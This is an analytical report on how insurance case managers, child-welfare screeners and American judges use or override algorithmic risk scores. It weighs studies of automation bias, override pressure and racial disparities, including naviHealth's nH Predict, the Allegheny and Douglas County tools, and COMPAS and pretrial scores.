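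### Why 90% is not an error rate

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth knew its model "has a 90% error rate" (quoted in Mealey's *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI*, 2026). They infer this rate from the share of denials reversed on appeal, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. But that share covers only the denials that people appealed.

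According to the complaint, people appeal roughly 0.2% of denials. At that rate, 100,000 denials lead to 200 appeals. If 90% of those appeals succeed, 180 denials are reversed, 20 stand, and nobody has tested the other 99,800. The next table compares these figures with the inspector general's rates for admissions, counting every reversal as a wrong denial.

| | 0.2% appealed, 90% reversed | 18% appealed, 95% reversed |
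|---|---|---|
| Denials | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Appealed | 200 | 18,000 |
| Reversed | 180 | 17,100 |
| Upheld | 20 | 900 |
| Untested | 99,800 | 82,000 |
| Lowest possible share wrong | 0.18% | 17.1% |
| Highest possible share wrong | 99.98% | 99.1% |

The complaint's figures are compatible with almost any error rate. The inspector general's figures do show that more than a sixth of the denials did not hold up, which is a serious problem even without the 90% figure.

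Appealing a denial takes stamina, so a confused patient with no family may never appeal, even with an excellent case. The daughter of Dolores Millam, who was recovering from a broken leg when UnitedHealthcare stopped paying, says she made about 100 phone calls to find out what had happened and where her mother could go. She lost her first two appeals before a judge ruled for her mother. Although people with strong cases might be expected to appeal more often, the denials that were never appealed are therefore not necessarily sounder than those that were.

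Appeal statistics also count denials rather than patients. Gary Bent's wife won two appeals and lost the third, a 67% success rate, but he was still sent home with a fever. He was back in hospital the next day with what proved to be bacterial meningitis. A former case manager told STAT that supervisors had her request new records as soon as a patient won an appeal, so that the review could start again. naviHealth says it may deny payment again because an obstacle to going home no longer exists, or because it disagrees with the outside reviewer.

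Even a complete count of wrong denials would measure errors in the whole process, including the physician's. The model's own error is the difference between the length of stay it predicted and the length the patient needed, which appeals don't record.

A falling reversal rate would not necessarily be good news either. The Senate subcommittee found that in December 2022 a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to identify cases likely to be appealed and act on them earlier. If an insurer corrected only those cases, it would lose fewer appeals, but patients unlikely to appeal would be no better off.

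### Rules on individual assessment

Long before nH Predict, a federal judge held in *Fox v. Bowen* (1987) that Medicare patients in nursing homes were entitled to individual assessment, and that blanket rules unsupported by law could not justify refusing them physical therapy.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, applied the same principle to software in a rule that took effect in January 2024. Medicare Advantage insurers must decide whether care is necessary "based on the circumstances of the specific individual", and may not rely on an algorithm that leaves those circumstances out. They can use their own coverage criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established. CMS told STAT that insurers may use software to help predict a length of stay, but may not end payment based on the prediction alone, and that a clinician must reassess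 the patient first.

The word "alone" leaves a gap, because a physician who reads the predicted date, glances at the notes and signs has not relied on the prediction alone, even though it may have determined the outcome. The Senate subcommittee complained that CMS had not explained how insurers should stop a predicted length of stay from influencing the assessment. It recommended that the committees that now oversee these reviews at each insurer write rules to prevent this influence. CMS also began audits in 2024 in which physicians re-examine denied requests, but the subcommittee doubted that the audits would catch enough wrongful denials to deter insurers, because many of the criteria are open to interpretation.

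Under Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, an insurer cannot refuse a claim or a prior authorisation as medically unnecessary until its medical director has reviewed the case individually. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. The law mainly affects people who are not in Medicare Advantage plans, because federal law displaces most state regulation of those plans.

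Individual review could have helped the patients on antibiotics, if their physician really hadn't read the notes. It would help less when a case manager, already over the limit for the year, decided not to ask for more days. The medical director could study that patient's file carefully and judge it independently without learning that the case manager who compiled it had thought the patient should stay.

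## Child welfare hotlines: staff who discount the score

Staff who answer the child abuse and neglect hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports the county should investigate. They reject their software's strongest recommendation at least a fifth of the time, whereas Polish job-centre clerks changed about one profile in 170. Like naviHealth's case managers, the hotline staff work with a prediction based on past cases, and their employer monitors how often they disagree with it.

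### How the Allegheny tool works

Suppose a teacher calls to say that a child keeps coming to school dirty and hungry. A call screener records the allegation, looks the family up in county records, and recommends either *screening in* the report (sending a caseworker to investigate) or *screening it out* (not investigating). The screener also runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county introduced in August 2016. The tool calculates a score from 1 to 20 using data such as earlier child welfare reports, criminal justice records and mental health treatment records. A supervisor then reads the file, the recommendation and the score, and makes the final decision. The caseworker who visits the family doesn't see the score.

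The first version of the tool estimated each child's chance of being reported again within two years if the county screened the report out, and of entering foster care within two years if the county screened it in. It displayed the higher of the two scores, or the highest score among all the children if the report concerned several. A version introduced in 2018 predicts only foster care. Both versions predict later events, so a high score doesn't mean that the allegation is probably true. Until 2018 the calculation did not include the type of allegation.

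If any child's foster-care score is 18 or more, the tool labels the report a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, staff can screen it out with a supervisor's approval. Supervisors decide every report anyway, so the main extra burden is writing down their reasons for others to review. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) found in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* that supervisors screened out 21% of the children with this label. Another study, which covers a shorter period and uses the labels that staff actually saw, puts the figure at 34%.

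### When the tool displayed the wrong score

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), the other study, makes use of a fault in the software. For roughly the tool's first year and a half, its database queries sometimes returned zero when the records contained something, so a family with several earlier reports could be scored as if it had none. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones displayed at the time. Most were the same or close, but some differed enough to add or remove the mandatory label. A "correct" score here means the one the tool should have displayed, which could still be a bad prediction.

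The analysis covers 11,802 referrals (reports to the hotline) and leaves out those that the county must investigate by law, because staff have no real choice about them. The tool influenced which families staff chose, though they screened in about 45% of referrals both before and after its introduction. Among referrals whose correct score called for the mandatory label, the share they screened in rose from 58% to 71%.

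Yet staff did not blindly follow the wrong scores, and so avoided many errors of omission. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of the referrals whose correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. Someone relying on the display alone would have screened in both groups at similar rates. Investigators later opened a case for more than half of the underestimated referrals that staff had screened in, compared with 15% of the others.

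Staff did less well when the tool exaggerated the risk. They screened in 66% of all referrals that displayed the mandatory label and 57% of those that displayed it by mistake, so they rejected the mistaken label in only 43% of cases. The 57% is close to the 58% of truly high-scoring referrals that staff screened in before they had the tool. This suggests that the mistaken label led to some needless investigations, although nobody knows what staff would have done about those families without it.

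The fault was also unusually easy to catch. Staff could see the family's real history in the same county records, so anyone who looked would notice that a low score made no sense. This check wouldn't help if the records were misleading, or if the formula gave too much weight to accurate information. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the screen displayed the score but none of its inputs. Displaying the inputs might have exposed the fault, or it might have persuaded staff that they didn't need to check the original records.

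### Racial disparities with and without the staff

Cheng and colleagues used the corrected scores to compare what staff did between August 2016 and May 2018 with what would have happened if the county had simply investigated every child with a score of 15 or more. The two middle rows of the table show percentages of all the children in each group.

| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
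| Screened in by score alone | 71.0% | 50.9% | 20 points |
| Score high, but staff screened out | 22.3% | 17.6% | |
| Score lower, but staff screened in | 13.1% | 19.5% | |
| Screened in by staff | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |

(The paper's text gives 29.5% where the table has 19.5%, but only 19.5% fits its totals.)

The staff's decisions produced a gap less than half as large as decisions based on the score alone would have. The researchers chose a cut-off that produces one of the larger gaps, but the staff's decisions were less unequal than decisions based on the score alone at every cut-off from 10 upwards. At first sight, this is the opposite of selective adherence, because the staff's departures from the score favoured the minority.

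Override rates calculated from the same totals make the result look less like a correction of racial bias. Staff screened out 31% of the Black children and 35% of the white children whom the score alone would have screened in. They screened in 45% of the Black children and 40% of the white children whom it would have screened out. So for a given recommendation, staff were slightly more likely to investigate Black families. The gap narrowed because staff overrode the score so often for both groups, and the score had picked out many more Black children. If staff had overridden it at the same rates for both groups, the gap would have been about 5 points. This doesn't prove that staff were biased, because Black children with high scores may have had higher scores than white children in the same range, or more serious allegations against their parents.

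The study gives a good reason not to let the score decide alone. The gap fell from 11.3 points before the tool to 9 afterward, but the study can't show that the tool helped, because the county introduced it for everyone at once while other policies were changing. Equal rates wouldn't necessarily be fair, either, if children in one group were in more danger.

The score alone would have been more accurate, at 51.0% compared with 46.5% for the staff. A decision to screen in counted as accurate if the child entered foster care within two years or somebody reported the child again within two months, and a decision to screen out counted as accurate if neither happened. Staff told the researchers that these were poor measures of abuse. Divorced parents, for instance, report each other out of spite. If a supervisor rightly screens out such a report and the father calls again a month later, the decision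 counts as inaccurate. Staff also said they were judging whether a child was safe now, whereas the foster care measure covers the next two years.

### Pressure not to override too often

The researchers observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors at the hotline in July 2021. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, a companion paper by Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), contains most of the evidence on organisational pressure. Supervisors felt this pressure too, and it came mainly from above them. Staff had attended or heard about monthly meetings at which the county's analytics team discussed how often they overrode the mandatory label. They knew of no official limit, but believed they had exceeded an unspoken one in some months. This makes overrides something to ration, much as in *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026), where caseworkers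 can make only a limited number.

Some staff admitted that they sometimes agreed with the tool against their own judgement. One said, "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". The written justification was meant to make people reflect, but staff found it tedious and doubted that anybody used what they wrote. When they got a reply, it usually explained why the score was right, and some staff stopped sending comments.

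These reports of pressure are hard to reconcile with the many overrides between 2016 and 2018. The pressure may have been real but fairly weak, since no one mentioned a numerical target like naviHealth's. Or it may have grown, since staff told Kawakami and colleagues that they now disagreed with the tool less often than they used to. The racial-disparity data, which suggest that staff acted independently, cover a period that ended more than three years before the interviews, so the office may have changed a good deal by the time staff reported pressure.

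The county had deliberately told staff little about the formula because it feared they would manipulate the inputs. Some staff experimented by calculating a score without one relative, then adding the relative back and comparing the results. One person thought the choice of allegation type might unfairly raise a score, so they avoided going "super crazy on allegations" when filling it in. Such a choice is not recorded as an override, just as an unticked box in a VioGén questionnaire is not.

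### What caseworkers in Colorado said to each other

Interviews depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (*Sociological Science*, January 2026), Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues instead analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where caseworkers discussed 207 reports of maltreatment. The meetings took place soon after the county had introduced its own risk score.

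The Douglas County score also runs from 1 to 20. It uses 460 pieces of information to predict whether a child will be removed from home within two years. At the time, children with scores below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal, and those with a score of 20 had a 35% chance. As part of a larger experiment, the county randomly chose which teams could see the score. All teams first reviewed the family's history and the new report, then discussed whether to investigate. Teams with access looked at the score only after reaching an initial view. They spent about twelve minutes on an average report, and sometimes as many as forty.

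When a very high or very low score matched the team's view, members noted the agreement with some satisfaction and moved on. They never questioned a score that agreed with them. They mostly ignored scores in the middle. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number" and didn't know what it meant. When a difficult discussion left the team undecided, they then saw a score of 8, which didn't help them decide. The software also displayed the percentage of children removed at each score. A team could have picked a percentage above which it would investigate, but none did.

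This is a serious limitation for a tool meant to help with uncertain cases. A score of 19 changes nothing if the team already wants to investigate, and a score of 11 doesn't help a team that can't decide.

Caseworkers discussed the score most when they disagreed with it, usually to explain why they thought it was wrong. Some said it relied too much on the past, so a family with a long record would score high whatever had just happened, while a family new to the agency would score low even after a serious incident. Others thought it overreacted to facts such as a parent's drinking, when they wanted to know whether the parent drove the child while drunk. They also said it couldn't take account of context, such as a new step-parent in the home, a counsellor already working with the family, or a caller with a grudge. In one case of suspected neglect, the team screened out a report with a score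 of 19 after noting that the child had food and soap and had got home from school.

Many of these objections are sensible, because the software did not use the new report. But some rested on the mistaken belief that parents' criminal records would raise the score, when the model contained no such records. Caseworkers had received three hours of training, and some admitted that they hadn't read the materials. The transcripts show how caseworkers justified their decisions, but not which decisions were correct, because a team can reject a score for a bad reason and still be right about the child, or give a plausible reason and be wrong.

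Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a team had decided to screen out an allegation of physical abuse, then saw a score of 16 and looked again at some unexplained cuts. In the other, a caseworker handling an allegation of sexual abuse was uncomfortable with a score of 20 and alerted the colleagues already dealing with the child. Both changes were towards more intervention. If half of the 207 reports had a visible score, the score changed about 2% of those decisions.

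The researchers also tested whether teams investigated high-scoring reports more often, and found no significant association. But the estimate is imprecise, and is compatible with the odds of an investigation being about three times as high at a score of 20 as at a score of 1. A complete lack of association would be surprising even if nobody had seen the scores, since a useful score and a competent team should agree fairly often.

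The caseworkers consulted the tool when procedure required it, made a game of guessing the number, and usually kept to their decision. This wasn't principled resistance, since they didn't refuse to open the tool, campaign against it or treat it as a threat to their profession. They knew they were on camera, which may have made them more dutiful. The tool was also new, and after a few years they might have come to trust it more or stopped reading it.

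Staff elsewhere have responded more to extreme scores. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, in which supervisors received a score alongside the usual records. Foster-care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk but changed little for the rest, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. Low scores can also influence decisions. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) found that access to a score reduced racial disparities in investigations among low-risk children. The two changed decisions in Douglas County are therefore not a good estimate of how much such scores influence child welfare staff in general.

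### What protected the staff's judgement

The best-supported explanation is that staff had information besides the score. In Allegheny they could check the original records, and they had spoken to the people involved. Kawakami and colleagues describe one case in which the score was high, apparently because it counted a father who the call screener knew was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another case the score was low, but the caller had described a worrying relative who was visiting. Staff overrode the tool both times. These cases show how a person could catch an error, and the study of the fault found that staff departed more often from wrong scores. Neither study measures how much worse staff would have done without the records or the phone call.

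Group discussion may also have helped. The hotline staff sat close together and consulted one another about difficult reports, and Cheng and colleagues suspect that this reduced individual biases. They couldn't test this because nobody recorded which reports the staff had discussed. In Douglas County every team deliberated, so there were no lone caseworkers to compare them with. Skitka's flight experiments are a reason for doubt, since adding a second crew member did not significantly reduce errors. But her crews were reacting to events as they flew, while the caseworkers had several minutes to discuss a report and usually did so before they saw the score.

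The evidence that professional training helps staff compensate for faulty scores is mixed. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that the hotline staff learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and wonder whether later recruits would do as well. In 2022, *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* examined the same fault and found no evidence that more experienced workers compensated for it better. Experience did affect their decisions, since according to the paper's abstract, senior workers were far more likely to screen in a referral with the same score. Training shared by the whole office could still matter, because comparing experienced staff with newer colleagues would not reveal its effect. By 2021, at least four of the nine call screeners in the interviews had never done the job without the tool.

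The effect of managers' tolerance is the hardest to judge. Allegheny's supervisors could screen out a mandatory referral and often did, so management must have tolerated many overrides. Yet some of the same staff said they had given in to the score to avoid trouble. No study assigned similar staff to stricter and more lenient managers, and the counties differed in their procedures, their software and how long they had used it. Allegheny could get some evidence from its own files by checking whether supervisors override less in the weeks after being criticised at a monthly meeting, and whether the investigations they then order find anything.

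## Risk scores in United States courts

A hotline supervisor in Allegheny County who rejects a high score may hear about it through a monthly meeting. American judges have no manager counting their overrides, and they can usually set a score aside with a few words. Judges would be among the freest final decision-makers if people followed algorithms only because of their superiors, but many state judges also have to win elections, and newspapers report it when a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime.

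### What a pretrial score shows a judge

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail until the case ends. The judge can order detention, release the defendant with or without conditions such as reporting to an officer, or set *money bail*, which the defendant must pay to get out. The judge mainly considers the risk that the defendant will miss court or commit a new crime, not whether the defendant is guilty. Many states use algorithms to predict that risk (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*).

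*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes the system in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judge receives a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The software calculates each score by adding up points for factors such as earlier convictions and pending charges, then turns the two scores into a recommendation. A 6 for new arrests always produces a recommendation to detain, which happens in about 16% of cases. The report also contains facts that the software does not use, including the defendant's race, home address and a detailed description of the charges.

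One defendant scored 4 for risk of a new arrest and 5 for risk of missing court, and the algorithm recommended release with regular reporting in person. According to the same report, the defendant was homeless and charged with endangering the welfare of children. A pretrial services officer had added that the defendant was a threat to others, showed signs of mental illness and was already on release for similar charges. The officer recommended a harsher decision than the algorithm did. The judge had little time to weigh the two recommendations. Judges in this city generally decide from the report before the hearing, which tends to last less than five minutes.

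### *State v. Loomis*

The best-known American ruling on risk scores concerns sentencing, where judges consider punishment and deterrence as well as risk. In 2013 police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, linked Eric Loomis to the car used in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. The sentencing judge received a report that included his results from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, which rated him high on all three of its risk scales. The judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

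Loomis appealed, objecting that he couldn't check how COMPAS had produced his scores because the company behind it kept the formula secret. He also argued that a sentence based on how similar people had behaved was not an individual sentence, and that the tool should not have taken his gender into account. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that he could check the facts that went into the scores, and that the judge had other information and was free to disagree with the scores. Under the ruling, a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

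The court also required every such report that contains COMPAS scores to warn judges in writing that the company, citing trade secrecy, does not disclose how the tool weighs its factors, and that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals. Judges must also be warned that some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk, that nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population, and that its developers did not design it for sentencing. Basque judges, by comparison, receive police risk scores with no warning about their reliability.

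A 2017 comment in the *Harvard Law Review* argued that the warning was unlikely to make judges much more sceptical. The warning tells judges that critics exist, but not how strong the criticisms are, and most judges can't evaluate a statistical tool themselves. The comment also argued that the court had overlooked the pressures on judges to use these scores. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, complained that the court itself had not properly understood COMPAS.

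These criticisms seem right. A judge who knows that the tool may overestimate the risk posed by some minority offenders still can't tell whether it has done so for the offender being sentenced. The word "Verify" on every message hardly helped Skitka's flight-simulator crews, even though they had accurate instruments to check. The court's distinction is also hard to apply. Judges may use a score to consider whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision, but an offender who can't will probably go to prison.

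The sentencing judge later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. He may have been right, but he had seen the scores before he chose the sentence, so neither he nor the court could check.

### Simulated decisions and a field trial

Experiments can make that check because some participants decide without a score. Green and Chen (2019) asked laypeople to read descriptions of defendants and predict what the defendants would do if released, and showed some participants an algorithm's prediction. *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's (2026) review of research on risk assessment in criminal justice, reports that participants who saw the prediction were more accurate than those who didn't, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone. The advice reduced false alarms about both Black and white defendants, though its effects differed by race among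 high-risk defendants. In a similar experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the advice.

A more accurate prediction doesn't always lead to a better decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites further work by Green and Chen in which risk assessments changed how heavily people weighed risk against other considerations. Someone who has just read that a defendant has a 40% chance of rearrest might think less about the job he would lose if jailed, even if the 40% figure is correct.

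Laypeople reading tidy descriptions are a poor substitute for judges, however. The first randomised field trial with judges tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which adds up points for nine factors, by providing it in some cases and not in others. Imai and colleagues (2023) and Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) analysed the trial, which covered 1,891 cases. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges who received the PSA followed its recommendations 70% of the time, but they were too lenient, and too harsh, about as often as judges without it. This was true for men and women and across racial groups.

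The 70% agreement rate doesn't show how much the PSA changed decisions. The null result also doesn't rule out a small effect. If the trial divided the cases evenly and about 30% of defendants reoffended, the difference between the two groups had a margin of error of roughly four percentage points. The PSA could therefore have prevented or caused a few dozen offences per thousand defendants without the trial detecting it.

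Ben-Michael and colleagues also compared the judges who worked alone with the PSA's own recommendations. The PSA misclassified more defendants and raised more false alarms than the judges did, so following it every time would have meant more unnecessary cash bail. This makes the null result look better for the judges, because their decisions didn't get measurably worse even though the advice they received was worse than their own judgement.

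Other studies compare courts before and after they adopt a tool. Viljoen and colleagues reviewed 22 observational studies and found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so the trial is better evidence even though it tested only one tool.

### Do judges' overrides improve on the algorithm?

In the mid-Atlantic city, judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. Angelova and colleagues examined 37,855 cases before 62 judges to find out whether these overrides improved outcomes.

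Judges differ in how many people they are willing to release, and a lenient judge may see more missed court dates than a strict one without being any worse at predicting them. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the 80% with the lowest scores had gone free instead:

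difference = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate.

Misconduct here means missing court or being arrested again before the case ends. Both rates cover only the people released. A positive difference means the judge chose worse than the algorithm would have.

Judges had overridden the algorithm and jailed some low-scoring defendants, so nobody could observe how those defendants would have behaved if released. The researchers estimated this by comparing judges. Defendants arrested at about the same time were assigned to judges almost at random, so the judges saw similar defendants, but some released nearly everyone below a given score while others released fewer. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate for these defendants against the misconduct rate among those released, drew a line through the points, and extended it to a release rate of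 100%. This gave an estimate of how much misconduct there would have been if everyone below that score had been released. They repeated this for other scores.

They estimated that 14.7% of all defendants would have committed misconduct if judges had released everyone. The algorithm recommended releasing slightly over 80% of defendants, and the estimate for that group was 13.8%. Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 128 of them (16%) miss court or get arrested. Following the algorithm would have led to about 110 such cases, and releasing 800 defendants at random would have led to about 118, so this judge did worse than random selection.

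The invented judge in the example is not unusually bad. The judges in the study released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct, a higher rate than the researchers estimate for releasing everybody. At their existing release rates, the judges increased misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points compared with the algorithm. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. The researchers estimate that 69% did worse than random selection. Angelova and colleagues kept the 90% and 10% figures in the abstract of the article they published in 2025.

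The 69% figure is imprecise. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could be less than half. The 90% figure is more certain, since a more cautious calculation, which extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge, still put the share at 87% or more. But 10% of 62 judges is about six people, and the estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify those six reliably. A judge's performance in the first half of their cases helped to predict their performance in the second half, so the differences between judges were not just luck.

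The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and had similar experience on the bench, although former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among them. The main difference seems to have been how judges used information that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to the aggravating factors that officers had noted. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for serious violence while on release.

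The weaker judges also set money bail more often, which makes their skill harder to assess. The study counts defendants who couldn't pay as detained. If a judge sets the same bail for a dangerous man with savings and a harmless man without, the dangerous man goes home and the harmless one stays in jail, even if the judge assessed both correctly. The judge is still responsible for that result, but better predictions wouldn't fix it.

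All 62 judges had the algorithm's advice, so this study, unlike the PSA trial, can't show whether the advice helped them. A score can improve a judge's decisions and still be better than the judge. The two studies reached different conclusions about whether judges or software predict better, but they tested different tools, and the city had developed its own using data on local defendants. Rambachan, analysing another set of bail decisions, estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes. That is a minimum, so it doesn't contradict the 90% figure, but it is a reason not to apply that figure to judges everywhere.

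### Recommendations and blame

If a judge releases a defendant who then kills someone, everyone can see the mistake, but nobody can see that a jailed defendant would have behaved well if released. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines whether a recommendation can make judges less afraid of the visible mistake.

In Kentucky, pretrial officers gave each defendant up to 24 points for risk. A total of 0 to 5 was low, 6 to 13 moderate, and 14 or more high. The officer described the case to a judge by phone and could mention the risk level. The judge then decided within a few minutes. In June 2011 a new state law recommended release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk, but the scoring method stayed the same. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

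Judges already had access to the risk levels, so if recommendations only pass on predictions, the law should have changed nothing. Albright's alternative explanation is that judges face less blame for a mistake if they were following the law's recommendation. Suppose a judge faces 1 unit of trouble for jailing someone and 5 for releasing someone who reoffends. The judge will then choose jail when the risk is above 1/5, or 20%. If the judge can point to the recommendation after a bad release, the 5 units might fall to 2.5, which would raise the threshold to 40%. The judge would now release a defendant with a 30% risk, even though the estimated risk is the same. In the earlier formula for overriding, this is a reduction in *F*, the penalty for following advice that turns out wrong.

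Before the law, judges gave 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants what Albright calls lenient bail, meaning no money bail. The law raised this share by about 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation. Albright also compared nearly identical defendants on either side of the cutoff between moderate risk (a score of 13) and high risk (14). Even before the law, those just below the cutoff were 6.5 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail, perhaps because "moderate" sounds better than "high". Afterwards the gap was 12.7 percentage points. The increase of 6.2 percentage points is large compared with the 16% of defendants with a score of 14 who got lenient bail.

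Some of this increase may have come from the predictions, because the law also required judges to consider the risk levels. Albright estimates that they had already done so in about 80% of cases. After correcting for the rest, she concludes that the recommendation increased lenient bail by 30–40% for defendants near the line. She also found that lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, even though judges could easily see without software that they were low risk.

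This is good evidence that the recommendation changed decisions, but weaker evidence that it did so by reducing blame, which Albright did not measure. The abstract of the 2024 version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* refers to "reputational cover" for judges. The April 2025 version refers to reduced liability, and in an undated abstract Albright writes more cautiously of "changing the cost of certain decisions". Judges may also have felt that they ought to do what the legislature recommended, or the recommendation may have changed their view of the risk. "Moderate" isn't a percentage, so a judge who hears that the state wants moderate-risk defendants released could reasonably conclude that their risk is lower than the label suggests.

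Some evidence from outside Kentucky fits the blame explanation. Albright cites a report that New York judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for his removal over low bail for a man who went on to kill, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then soon returned to normal. Misconduct changed little, so the extra scrutiny made judges more compliant without noticeably improving their decisions. Judges might also get tougher before an election whatever the algorithm recommends, but either way their use of the advice changed with the level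 of public scrutiny.

Kentucky's judges still ignored the recommendation in many cases. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67%, but would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendation. This is compatible with Albright's larger effect, because she counted decisions not to set money bail, while the 4-point rise counts people who were released. Some of the defendants who avoided money bail would otherwise have paid it and been released anyway.

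### Racial disparities in overrides

In an earlier study of the same reform, summarised by Lee and colleagues, Albright found that Kentucky judges overrode the recommendation and set harsher bail more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. Their discretion widened the racial gap in pretrial detention. Megan Stevenson, an economist who has also studied the reform, told The Intercept (2020) that judges took a moderate score to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black ones.

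This is selective adherence, and there are signs of it in Virginia too, where judges use risk scores in sentencing. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that departures from the algorithm's advice were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants. Judges also showed leniency to young defendants despite their high scores. That may have been deliberate, since a judge can think a 19-year-old likely to reoffend and still consider him less to blame.

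Discretion doesn't always widen racial gaps, as the Allegheny figures showed. Angelova and colleagues compared defendants with the same potential for misconduct and found that about a third of judges in the mid-Atlantic city had smaller racial gaps in release than the algorithm. The judges who predicted misconduct better also tended to treat racial groups more equally, so accuracy and fairness did not generally conflict in that court. In the researchers' survey, the weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the stronger ones emphasised mental health, drug use and money.

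### Should these results calm fears of automation bias?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the research "should assuage fears" that risk scores cause automation bias. They cite the null result in the PSA trial, judges' frequent overrides, and Virginia judges' declining use of scores over time. They are right that American judges do not simply approve whatever the algorithm recommends. The mid-Atlantic judges released more than half of the people it recommended detaining.

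But judges who override often can still have a low correction rate. The review also doesn't discuss Albright's study, in which a recommendation that judges could dismiss in two words changed a substantial share of decisions. In the mid-Atlantic city, release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation switched from release to detain. Both results show that the advice influenced judges, but neither proves that they deferred too much, since some of the advice was presumably good.

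An average effect of zero can also conceal automation bias in some judges. Suppose two judges each decide 500 cases with a score. The first uses it to avoid 20 mistakes, while the second trusts it too much and makes 20 new ones. A trial that pooled their cases would find no effect. Separate results for men and women or for Black and white defendants might not reveal the problem either, because the difference is between the judges. Nobody has shown that this happened in the PSA trial, but the large differences in skill among the mid-Atlantic judges make it plausible. A larger trial could test for it by estimating the effect separately for each judge.

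Judges sometimes make worse decisions when they override an algorithm's advice. If 90% of the judges in one city did worse than the algorithm, excessive trust in it was probably not their main problem. An official worried about automation bias might encourage more overrides, but this would have made that court's decisions worse unless the extra overrides were much better than the existing ones.

The review is least reassuring about decisions made outside the courtroom. One of the two works it cites for these fears is about public administration, and the other, by Romeo and Conti, also covers healthcare. Judges have more authority than most people who receive algorithmic advice, so their frequent overrides are poor evidence of what a naviHealth case manager or a Polish job-centre clerk will do. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi themselves caution that the good studies cover only a few tools, nearly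 all in American courts.

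## Experiments on when and how the advice is shown

Eric Loomis's judge saw the COMPAS scores before he chose a sentence. A common way to limit the influence of such advice is to have people record their own judgement before they see it. This should reduce *anchoring*, the tendency to start from the first figure one sees and adjust too little. In the benefit office, the official would write down "refer" or "no sign of fraud" before seeing the 78.

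Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, describe two earlier experiments that support having people make their own judgement before they see the algorithm's. Green and Chen found that people predicted defendants' behaviour most accurately when they did this. Buçinca and colleagues asked people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal, and those who answered before seeing an AI's advice coped better when the advice was wrong.

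### Judging defendants before or after the advice

Agudo and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, they told 150 people in Spain that an AI would help them judge three criminal cases, though no AI was actually involved. For each case, participants read seven witness statements, all pointing towards guilt or all towards innocence, and the supposed AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. The rating fitted the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

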